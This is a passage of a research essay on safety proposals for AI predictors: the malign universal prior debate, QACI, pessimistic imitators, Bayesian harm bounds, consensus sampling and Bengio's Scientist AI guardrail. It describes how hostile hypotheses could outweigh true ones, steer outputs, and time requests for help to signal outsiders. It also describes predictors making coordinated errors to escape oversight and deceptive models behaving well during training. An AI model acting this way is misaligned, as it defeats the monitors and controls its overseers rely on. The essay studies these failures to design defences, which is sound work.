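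Christiano adds that a civilisation can attempt this with a probability of 1% and ignore it otherwise. Only a hundredth of the program's weight then leads to an attack, a reduction of about 7 bits. If hostile hypotheses start with an advantage of 50 bits, they still have an advantage of about 43 bits.

We could also use a speed prior, which penalises a program by roughly the logarithm of its running time. A program that runs for a trillion trillion steps would be penalised by about 80 extra bits. This could reduce the weight of hypotheses that must run until life evolves, but the intended hypothesis may also compute an entire universe and so get a similar penalty. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that even a fast program might search for and run another program, which could have its own goals.

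### Whether the attackers would cancel out

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, some will push one way and some the other. They might foresee this and not try. Xu gives several reasons to doubt that this would protect us. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilisation may outweigh all the others combined. Different civilisations may also care about different decisions. And if a hundred equally strong civilisations want to influence the same decision, each could try with a probability of 1%, so that usually only a few compete. Christiano expects them to bargain with each other and act together on a compromise.

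Wyeth is less sure that civilisations in computable universes could coordinate, because they may find it hard to predict each other. But the mixture would still predict badly if they failed to coordinate. If hostile hypotheses hold 99% of the weight and that weight is split evenly between two answers, the mixture gives each answer a probability of about 50%, whatever the evidence in our world suggests.

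Christiano also argues that cancelling limits itself. If few civilisations try to influence the prior, each one that tries gains a lot, so more will join. They stop joining only when competition makes it no longer worthwhile, and by then the attackers hold most of the weight.

A related hope is that everyone learns to distrust simplicity priors and so doesn't use them for important decisions. Attackers would then have no one to influence. Xu thinks this could fail if some universe has so much computing power that people there start using the prior as soon as they discover it.

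### Whether a good predictor should believe it

Perhaps the predictor is right. If the evidence makes it likely that we are in a simulation, a rational person should believe that too, and following the prior is good reasoning rather than a defeat. This was Wyeth's original view.

Wyeth gave up the argument because Solomonoff's method doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer inside the world it is predicting. Under the prior, the data could come from the middle of a star or a random dust cloud. Data from a robot's camera are therefore surprising, and a hypothesis about simulators gains credit by explaining them, because simulators would only bother to simulate a decision maker. But we already know that any predictor in our world has to run on some physical device, so we wouldn't give the simulators the same credit. Wyeth compares the argument to saying that you probably have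 a creator who resembles you, because you could so easily have been a rock.

Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point in a review of Xu's post. A hypothesis about an AI's inputs needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which connect events in the world to the data the AI receives. Simulators can make these rules very short by building the simulation around the AI's point of view. Kosoy therefore sees the problem as much broader than Solomonoff's prior. It could affect any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, describes the world only through its own inputs and outputs, and can work out what other civilisations might do. Using a speed prior or a neural network would not automatically prevent the problem.

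### Limits on computation

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, since that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks this undermines step 4. Agents inside a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. They could only simulate people who use a practical substitute, and someone who needs answers soon will choose one that favours fast programs. A program that computes an entire universe is extremely slow, so such a substitute would give it little weight. The agents therefore can't influence the priors they are able to study, and no one uses the exact prior that they can influence.

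Timing is also a problem. If the substitute does include the agents' own world, then simulating its user means simulating a copy of themselves, and the copy runs more slowly than they do. They might not find out what they should have written until it is too late to write it.

One reply under the post is that the agents don't need an exact simulation. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals the officials will trust without building a copy of the government, and a chess program can play well with a very crude model of how its opponent thinks several moves ahead. nostalgebraist answers that the approximation errors may not stay small, because the agents' model of the prior contains models of other agents, who have a still cruder model of the prior, and so on. No one in the discussion offers a formal model that would settle whether the errors remain manageable.

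Someone could instead limit the prior to programs below a certain length and running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that this version is computable and has a similar bound on its total error. Another replies that a program with goals could satisfy that bound and still save its errors for when they serve those goals.

### Cohen and Hutter's rebuttal

Suppose the agents can find the important data in other worlds and choose some to imitate. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a shorter program would choose directly from the important data and output the result, without the agents. The hostile hypothesis has to describe both that choice and a civilisation that makes it, so it should be longer. The direct program contains no agents with a motive to insert an error later.

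Cohen and Hutter also deny that a hypothesis about such agents is simpler because the agents can write their message in a convenient place. They argue that the agents still have to choose our camera out of everything they could imitate, and that specifying this choice takes as much information as locating the camera directly. They add that if a hypothesis about deceptive beings were the simplest explanation of a robot's data, we should believe something similar about our own lives. Wyeth's point about predictors that ignore their own hardware may answer this last argument, since our judgement may differ from the machine's.

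Cohen and Hutter claim more broadly that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation. This doesn't contradict the paper by Cohen and colleagues about optimising against an imitator, because here the AI only imitates.

Michael Cohen raised another difficulty in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The agents can't see which part of their world the program reads. In one of Cohen's examples, the program has 80 output instructions, and each could mean "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", which makes 3^80 combinations. Nothing the agents observe favours one combination over another, so specifying the correct one takes about 127 bits. The agents may also believe that someone will stop running their world as soon as its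 output is wrong, in which case a deliberate error would end their world.

Christiano answers that the agents can ignore the parts of their world they can't control and write in many of the parts they can control at once. For example, they could build enormous structures or produce the most energetic events in their universe. The people who built a camera on Earth weren't trying to make it easy for a simple program to find. Christiano therefore thinks that agents who are trying to do this have a huge advantage, even though they arrive later in history and in a more crowded world.

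Cohen later put rough numbers on the disagreement.

| What the program needs | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits |
| The program has not produced any output before they can control it | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 bits |
| Total for the hostile route | 96 bits |
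| Direct choice of important data, without agents | 30 bits |

On these figures, the direct program outweighs the hostile one by 2^66, or more than 70 billion billion to one. But Cohen's ranges are wide enough that the hostile program could outweigh the direct one instead. His low estimates for the hostile program add up to 47 bits, while his high estimate for the direct program is 100 bits.

Christiano replied that a program could search many worlds for signals that agents had deliberately made easy to find, which would reduce the bits needed for several of the hostile route's steps. He thought it extremely likely that such signals are easier to specify than "data that someone would want to influence". Cohen agreed that the search would save a lot, and tentatively put the difference between the two searches at no more than 8 to 15 bits. A difference of 15 bits changes a hypothesis's prior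 weight by a factor of about 33,000.

### How large the ratio could be

Some safety proposals could tolerate hostile hypotheses if their total weight were not too many times that of the true one. Under a voting rule that Kosoy has sketched, for example, the system asks a person for help more often as this ratio grows. Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 (about 10^30) or more. Hostile hypotheses could reach that ratio if their programs were 100 bits shorter than the true one's, which is less than it takes to store the phrase "Hello, world!"

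Kosoy replies that the ratio should be large only if a story about simulators makes the laws of our universe much easier to describe. In that case, we are almost certainly in a hostile simulation already, and the risk from AI is a minor concern. The simulators would probably switch us off once they had what they wanted.

Christiano doesn't accept that the second case follows. The simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer might work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that doesn't mean reality itself works that way. A ratio in the machine's prior would support a belief about our own world only if our prior matched the machine's very closely. He thinks we would probably write down a prior with obvious philosophical mistakes, and that attackers would exploit them.

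Kosoy thinks we can get close enough, and points out that the story about simulators could provide extra compression only by explaining something that physics leaves unexplained, such as the exact values of certain constants. Its success would be a remarkable coincidence unless we really were in a simulation.

Kosoy has also suggested a way to remove the attackers' advantage in bridge rules. The prior would use simplicity to choose the laws of physics, but would draw the bridge rules from a large set of randomly built machines that run quickly. A complicated connection between the world and the camera would then reduce an honest hypothesis's prior weight only slightly. Christiano considered a similar idea and worried about giant universes that perform every possible computation and leave the bridge rule to pick out the useful one. Kosoy calculates that the new prior would give this approach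 far less weight than writing the computation as a short program. Christiano still worries that attackers would exploit any gap that remained. Kosoy replies that agents who evolved in universes that a biased prior weights heavily would tend to share its bias, and so would mostly aim at the wrong targets.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well we could write down a prior. If the machine's prior matches our considered judgement, Kosoy's dilemma is a strong reason to expect a modest ratio. But a mismatch of a few dozen bits in the attackers' favour would multiply their weight by billions, and no one has shown how to rule that out.

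### QACI as a test case

Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal depends directly on this ratio. It would guide an AI by what a user would have answered to a different question. Before anyone launches the AI, the user generates a random file of several gigabytes to mark the original question, and later saves a second file with an answer.

The mathematical definition of the AI's goal adds up many guesses about where these files are. Each guess uses a program that could find the question file in some possible world, and shorter and faster programs get more weight. A program could contain its own copy of the file, but the file is one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, so such a program would get negligible weight. For each guess, the definition replaces the random file with a real question, such as a request for an action that would save the world, and works out what the answer file would have contained. The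 user can pass an unfinished answer to another round. Eventually the answers should produce a rule for scoring actions, and the AI picks the action with the best weighted score.

Leake hopes that the correct guesses will outweigh the rest, and distinguishes two ways a guess can fail. In a naive mislocation, the program finds something that isn't the question, so changing it gives a garbled answer. In an adversarial mislocation, the program finds files that someone planted for it to find. The culprit could be the AI, trying to make its task easier, or a distant civilisation that wants to control the AI.

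The two failures affect a weighted sum very differently. Suppose the correct guesses have 1% of the weight, and every score lies between 0 and 1. If the other 99% produce text that contains no scoring rule and give every action the same score, the correct guesses still decide the outcome. If 2% of the weight instead belongs to planted files that all favour the same bad action, that action wins. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of adversarial to correct weight, and a hostile advantage of 100 bits would make the correct guesses irrelevant.

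Naive failures are harmless only if they don't favour particular actions. Suppose 10,000 wrong guesses split 99% of the weight equally and give every action a random score. Their total varies by about 0.003 from one action to the next, which is less than the 0.01 that the correct guesses contribute. But the AI searches for the action with the highest total. Among a million worthless actions, the one most favoured by the noise would gain about 0.014, enough to beat a typical good action.

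Leake defends against planted files by counting only question-and-answer pairs that precede the AI, which the definition locates through a third file. The AI could then fill its whole future with easily found copies of these files without affecting its goal, as long as most of the weight is on hypotheses that identify its first launch correctly. The defence is weaker against a civilisation that can simulate our world, because it could copy all three files and arrange them in the right order.

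## Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

A weighted sum follows the hostile hypotheses as soon as they outweigh the correct ones. A more cautious system would keep every hypothesis with posterior weight above some threshold, act only when they all agree, and otherwise ask a person or do nothing. One correct hypothesis can then block a bad action, even if hostile hypotheses hold 99% of the weight. But a hostile hypothesis can block good actions in the same way, so the system may have to ask for help very often.

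### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to a system that learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator. The system has no separate training period in which mistakes are harmless. It acts in the real world from the start, and learns about the demonstrator only on the steps where it hands over the choice. On each step, it does the following:

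1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight. It keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% and α = 0.1, it keeps the first three.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
3. It picks an action with those probabilities. They add up to less than one if the hypotheses disagree, and it uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

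Suppose the demonstrator answers customer complaints, and the third hypothesis is hostile.

| | Refund | Replacement | Publish the customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Imitator | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help the other 25% of the time. A Bayesian mixture of the three would publish the address about 3% of the time.

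The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis staying among those the imitator keeps. Bad luck can lower its posterior weight, but a large fall is unlikely. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. The chance that a true hypothesis with prior weight w ever drops out is therefore at most α/w. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, that chance is at most 1% over the system's whole lifetime.

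As long as the true hypothesis remains among the plausible ones, the imitator never picks an action more often than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also choose that action when the imitator asks for help. If the imitator asks with probability q, the action's total probability is at most 1 + q times its probability if the demonstrator always acted. An action that the demonstrator never takes therefore never happens. For other actions, the 1 + q factors multiply over time. If q is 1% on each of 100 steps, a sequence of events could become up to 2.7 times as likely.

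The imitator therefore has to ask less and less often. The paper proves that the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time, although the queries may never stop completely. The main theorem follows from this result and states that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

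These bounds are very loose. With two possible actions and the values of w and α above, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10^19. Halving both w and α makes that bound 16 times larger. The bound on a rare event's probability also shrinks very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Starting with a long series of demonstrations would usually help, because it would raise the true hypothesis's weight before the imitator takes over.

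The imitator did much better than its bounds guaranteed in a toy example. The demonstrator was a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses, one of them true. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

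Cohen and colleagues use the same pessimistic imitator to fix the KL penalty, which is unreliable with an ordinary Bayesian imitator because that imitator gives some probability to things people never do. As long as the true hypothesis remains among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, so it can't do anything the demonstrator never does.

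"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator rules out only what it is sure the person would never do, while a pessimistic one rules out whatever the person might never do, as far as it can tell from the data. Sometimes this leaves no permitted action, so the optimiser must be allowed to stop and ask for help.

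No one can yet run this method on a language model, because the exact version requires far too much computation and the paper calls a practical approximation an open question. The proposal would also limit how far an AI system could surpass people, since it rules out radically inhuman behaviour.

### A bound on the probability of harm

The same set of plausible hypotheses can be used to check actions that another AI system proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct. Suppose nine members put the risk of an action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, but the tenth member may be right. Only the highest estimate is certain to be at least as high as the true risk.

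Real theories differ in plausibility, so the bound takes the highest estimate among those that pass the threshold:

P(H = 1 | x, Z, τ*) ≤ max over i in I(α) of P(H = 1 | x, Z, τᵢ).

Here H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation together with the proposed action, and Z is everything observed so far. τ* is the true theory, τᵢ is the i-th theory, and I(α) is the set of theories that pass the threshold α. The threshold works as it does for the imitator. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the inequality holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. A guardrail would block any action for which the right-hand side is too high.

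If the true theory is in the set, the inequality follows immediately, because the maximum over a set can't be lower than any value in it. Getting the true theory into the set is harder and requires realizability. If the true theory has zero prior weight, no α is small enough to include it. Even if its weight is positive, choosing α requires estimating that weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general advice on how to do so. If α is too high, the set can exclude the true theory, and if it is too low, the set includes so many theories that nearly every action is dangerous according to at least one of them.

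The 2024 paper's experiment shows this trade-off. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and any payout above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and sometimes did worse, with both less reward and more explosions.

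The guarantee covers only the low, cautious values of α in that range. The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted theories, so keeping the failure probability to 10% requires an α below about 1/10,000. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Taking the maximum can help when two theories agree on all past data. Suppose one predicts when harm happens and the other predicts when someone records it. They agree until the recording system fails, so earlier data can't separate them. If α is small enough, the guardrail is likely to keep both. It could then block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the theory about actual harm classifies tampering as harmful. But some simple theories that classify harmless actions as harmful may also fit any amount of data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open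 how to limit the resulting overcaution.

### How many questions the system has to ask

In a comment on Michael Cohen's 2021 post about the imitator, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which any safe system has to ask many questions. There are N hypotheses about a person, one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the correct one, and all the others lead to the same catastrophic action. The system can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it may have to ask about all N.

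If the hypotheses have equal weight, N is one divided by the correct hypothesis's prior weight. Christiano thinks a correct model of a person probably has a weight below 2 to the power of −10^14, which would require an absurd number of questions. Cohen replied that real hypotheses would disagree about far more than one decision each. At first, each answer might eliminate half of them. The slow phase would begin only when most of the remaining hypotheses could predict well and were erring on purpose. Its length would then depend on the ratio of the hostile hypotheses' weight to the correct one's.

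Kosoy's voting rule makes this precise in a simplified setting. Each question has two possible answers, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Hostile hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most e, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least d. The system first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below d. It then gives an answer only if the weight behind it exceeds the weight against it by more than e, or if no remaining hypothesis opposes it. Otherwise, it asks the person for the answer and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted the other one.

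An answer that leads by more than e would still lead if the hostile hypotheses were removed. Kosoy assumes that following the remaining hypotheses is safe. An answer that no hypothesis opposes must be correct, because the true hypothesis is never eliminated.

The number of questions follows in two steps:

1. Let S be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses. The system asks only when the two sides differ by at most e, so the larger side weighs at most (S + e)/2. The person's answer eliminates one side, which at least halves the amount by which S exceeds e. After about log₂(1/e) questions, S is at most about 2e.
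2. From then on, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least d. There can be at most about 2e/d more questions.

The total number of questions is therefore log(1/e) + e/d, up to constant factors. If d is 2^−100 and e is ten times as large, the first term is about 97 and the second is 10, so the system asks a little over 100 questions in its lifetime. If e/d is 2^100, which Christiano considers a serious possibility, the second term is about 10^30. A person answering a billion questions a second would need about 3,000 times the age of the universe to answer them all. In Christiano's case of the lone dissenter, e/d is N − 1, so the system still has to ask about N questions under this rule.

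Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions needed for people who behave predictably. For people whose choices are partly random, hostile hypotheses could shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors, and he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of e/d. A ratio of 10 would then require hundreds of questions.

The worst case requires the hostile hypotheses to err at different times. Cohen expects many of them to err at the same moments, because some decisions matter more than others, and one answer would then eliminate all the ones that err together. Spreading out the errors would exhaust the people answering the system's questions, but a hypothesis that errs early is eliminated before it can gain from their exhaustion. Christiano doubts that capable hostile hypotheses would err together at a moment when the system is almost sure to ask.

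### Whether this carries over to neural networks

Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that requiring consensus would probably not work for neural networks. A trained network is a single hypothesis, so the obvious way to get 100 hypotheses is to train 100 networks, which takes 100 times as much compute.

If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a benign network, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one. But Demski thinks our uncertainty is mostly about the training method as a whole. If there is a 10% chance that the method always produces benign networks and a 90% chance that it never does, the chance of getting a benign one is 10%, however many networks someone trains. Evan Hubinger made a similar objection under Cohen's post, citing evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike and may become more alike as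 they grow.

Cohen accepts that an ensemble of networks may share errors, and says he has solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. He suggests keeping the runners-up instead of retraining a network many times, because he thinks any method that finds a good hypothesis must have considered many others along the way. Demski objects that networks from earlier in a training run closely resemble the final one and are mostly worse versions of it. Cohen expects very capable networks to consider diverse hypotheses internally, but neither he nor Demski had a method for extracting them.

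Another objection is that a benign hypothesis could drop out through bad luck. Demski gives the example of imitating Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers and butter. Suppose the benign hypothesis happens to be right about flowers, while a hostile one is right about butter. If butter then becomes important in Sally's life, the benign hypothesis may lose so much weight that it drops out, and the remaining hostile hypotheses could then agree on a wrong answer.

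The theorem about the true hypothesis guarantees that such a fall is unlikely, but it doesn't apply if every hypothesis is partly wrong. Suppose each new topic doubles or halves the benign hypothesis's weight relative to a hostile one, with equal probability. After 10,000 topics, the ratio will typically have moved up or down by a factor of around 2^100. The benign hypothesis will eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

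Cohen replied that if a hostile hypothesis can contain knowledge about butter, there should also be a benign one that does. An intelligent system could also combine the knowledge in two hypotheses into a better one. The outcome would then still depend on the relative weight of benign and hostile hypotheses. This argument is plausible if the system searches every reasonable hypothesis, but a practical search might find the hostile hypothesis and miss its benign counterpart. Cohen says he has no method that reliably finds the benign ones.

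Demski's most serious objection is that a request for help is itself an output, which a hostile hypothesis can trigger at any time by disagreeing. It could make a self-driving car hand over control just before a crash, or send a message to someone outside through the timing of the requests. Developers can't avoid this by keeping the system in a safe setting until the requests stop, because for general programs there is no computable limit on how long that could take.

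Cohen thinks the car example is manageable. The system could warn a person a few steps ahead, and the person could start driving in a simulator before taking control. He also points out that a hostile hypothesis can trigger only one request before its wrong prediction eliminates it. If it chooses one moment out of a million, the timing of that request conveys about 20 bits. Other hypotheses could disrupt a longer message by triggering their own requests, and the developers could disrupt it by adding random ones. Cohen doubts that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction.

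Demski remained unconvinced because he assumes that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel to the outside world. Cohen accepts that as a cautious attitude for choosing research, but not as an estimate of what would probably happen. How much hostile hypotheses could communicate also depends on e/d. If the ratio is 10, they can time a few dozen requests at most, but if it is 2^100, the number of requests they can time is practically unlimited. Kosoy's proof doesn't cover this danger because it assumes that asking is always safe.

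### Sampling from several models

Some later work replaces the posterior with a small group of existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models that can each generate outputs and compute the probability of any given output. The paper's algorithm either returns an output or abstains, and its risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if no one knows which those are. It is meant for dangers that no one can detect by inspecting the output, such as a hidden message in an image.

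The method takes the median of the models' probabilities for each output. Suppose one model out of five produces a harmful image half the time and the others almost never do. Averaging the models would produce that image about 10% of the time, while the median probability is close to zero. The median is less strict than the pessimistic imitator's minimum, so a low probability from one model can't rule out an output that is likely under the others.

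The method works only if the safe models' outputs overlap. If three models would each answer a question correctly but in different words, the median probability of each wording could be close to zero, and the algorithm would nearly always abstain. It also can't filter out a harmful output that most of the models are likely to produce.

A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones. Its algorithm tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts to sample an output, and uses these to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the decision. Neither method needs a true hypothesis in the pool, but both need enough safe models that behave alike on good outputs. This is hard to verify if the dangers are undetectable.

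## The argument that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to find

Pooling several models helps only if enough of them are safe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues instead propose training a single predictor, in a design called Scientist AI. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take many errors that fit together, and very few possible predictors make such errors.

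### How the predictor would work

The predictor estimates how likely one statement is, given another. The statements can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Training pushes the estimates towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, under a prior that favours short explanations.

Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites the dataset so that every record is true. Proven theorems, program outputs and direct measurements stay as plain facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone said it. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes "this page stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true.

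The predictor then has to explain these records. For any claim, it must consider the explanation that the claim is true, so it has to give a probability to "the Earth is flat". As Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast, repetition alone wouldn't make the claim likely, since a shared false belief fits the rest of the data better. Users can later ask the predictor about the world directly, whereas an ordinary language model predicts what a person would write, including flattery and lies.

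Separate code, the guardrail, controls which answers the system releases. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise that probability by 10% or more. It can screen another AI system's actions in the same way.

A hundred answers that each raise the odds of harm by 5% could together multiply them by about 130, so Bengio and colleagues set a second limit for the whole deployment. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers, by more than this limit. They have to assume that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would stay within the limit.

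### The argument in steps

1. The harms in question, such as escaping human oversight, require coordination. The predictor has to rate many harmful steps as safe, and its other answers have to be consistent with that.
2. Such patterns of error are rare among randomly initialised predictors, even among those with the same training loss.
3. Training doesn't directly reward these patterns. It scores a predictor on how closely it matches the posterior for a fixed dataset, never on what its answers bring about.
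4. Training can therefore favour dangerous predictors only by accident, and it is unlikely to do so strongly enough to make up for their rarity.

Step 3 rules out some common practices, such as choosing between two versions by checking which one forecast better after release, because a predictor can do well on that test by making its own forecasts come true. It still allows developers to add what they observe after release to the dataset for a later training run. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers.

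The formal condition, called consequence-invariance, requires training to treat two futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish between them. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the marker and still be accurate. But left and right are mirror images under the prior. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't bring the marker to +5 from everywhere, because any pull towards +5 when the marker is on the right must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 when it is on the left. The predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

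### Theorem 5.26

The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands, narrow ranges of training loss such as 0.500 to 0.501. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they make their errors on different questions. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training,

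probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the overall probability is at most one in a billion.

The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, so whether it is reassuring depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell. If R_shell is 10^−100 and C_bad is 10^99, the bound is 10%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

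A simpler result, which doesn't need C_bad, is that with enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. The theorem that uses C_bad is meant to cover the earlier steps, when training could pass through a dangerous predictor or stop at one.

### Fifty errors with one cause

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses the board game Go to explain why dangerous predictors would be rare. If only one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. The 2026 paper has a similar example, in which a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. This requires 10,000 errors by the guardrail. If each error has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The paper calls this calculation an independence heuristic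 and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Errors can be far more likely to occur together when they are not independent. Suppose a harmful plan needs 50 specific errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If they are independent, the joint probability is 10^−100. But suppose all 50 steps of the plan involve the same toxic compound. A predictor that confuses the compound's name with that of a food additive will rate all 50 steps as safe. If 1 predictor in 100 has this confusion, the joint probability is 1 in 100.

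| Independent causes of the 50 errors | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| 50, with one error each | 10^−100 |
| 10, with five errors each | 10^−20 |
| 5, with ten errors each | 10^−10 |
| 1, with all fifty errors | 10^−2 |

The probability of each single error is the same in every row, so we can't determine which row applies by measuring how often the predictor errs on individual questions. The formal argument uses the "effective number of independent" errors that harm requires, which is one in the last row. The argument therefore works only if harm requires many wrong answers with many separate causes.

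Language could easily be a common cause of errors. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out drift in the meaning of the predictor's unobserved statements. If its notion of "harm" drifted, every guardrail estimate could be wrong in the same direction. The paper argues that drift is dangerous only if it favours the harmful plan, and that statements with drifted meanings would tend to clash with paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data. That seems reasonable for a common word like "harm", but less so for a compound that appears in only a few records.

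An appendix represents a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each question. Predictors in the same loss band have arrows of about the same length, and a predictor is harmful only if an unusually large part of its arrow lies along a few coordinates. If 50 of a million coordinates matter for harm, a random arrow has on average 0.005% of its squared length along those 50. If harm requires 1%, the appendix's formula gives a share of dangerous predictors below 10^−9,000.

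This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. Suppose instead that predictors in the band make nearly all their errors on the same 1,000 difficult questions, including the 50 that matter. A typical arrow then has 5% of its squared length along those 50, and the formula no longer shows that dangerous predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Dangerous predictors are rare only if harmful errors are not among the errors that predictors in a band commonly make.

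### What counting can show about neural networks

Counting possible behaviours is a poor guide to what neural networks learn. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 labelled photos of cats and dogs and labels 1,000 new ones. There are 2^1,000 ways to label the new photos, and all of them fit the training data equally well. Only about one in 10^216 gets at least 95% of the new photos right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would almost certainly fail. Ordinary networks often succeed because initialisation and training make some behaviours enormously more likely than others.

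Theorem 5.26 avoids the crudest form of this mistake because R_shell weights predictors by how often random initialisation produces them, instead of counting them all equally. But the reasons for expecting R_shell to be tiny still come largely from counting how many ways a predictor can be wrong.

Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. Evan Hubinger has argued that trained models could easily turn out deceptive, because a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, and there are far more such goals than benign ones. Dangerous models are therefore common if we count goals, even though they are rare if we count patterns of answers. We can't turn either count into a probability without knowing how initialisation and training weight the possibilities.

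Training could also favour dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. A network trained only to copy strong Go players gets better at winning without being rewarded for it. Scientist AI is supposed to explain what people say instead of imitating them, which removes the most obvious way this could happen. But predicting people well still requires a good model of how they plan and deceive. A small change might make the predictor use that model to choose its own answers, and this one change could cause all the errors required for a harmful plan.

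*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes a stronger claim, that the model which predicts best is likely to choose its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules. If so, C_bad could be huge even though consequences play no part in training. A commenter objects that the argument assumes an advanced agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could favour dangerous predictors through ordinary features such as capability, but they expect any such correlation to be accidental and limited.

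They give a similar reply to the worry that a hidden optimiser could form inside the network. They argue that the optimiser would have to appear in the predictor's stated explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. But that penalty could be very small. Suppose the objective uses log loss and gives 10% of its weight to 100 million safety questions. On 50 of them, the posterior puts the risk at 60% and the predictor puts it at 1%. Each error adds about 2 nats of loss on its question, but together the errors raise the average loss by only about a ten-millionth of a nat. Such a predictor could have almost the same loss as a harmless one, so the argument still depends on how rare such predictors are within their band.

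### When the posterior is wrong

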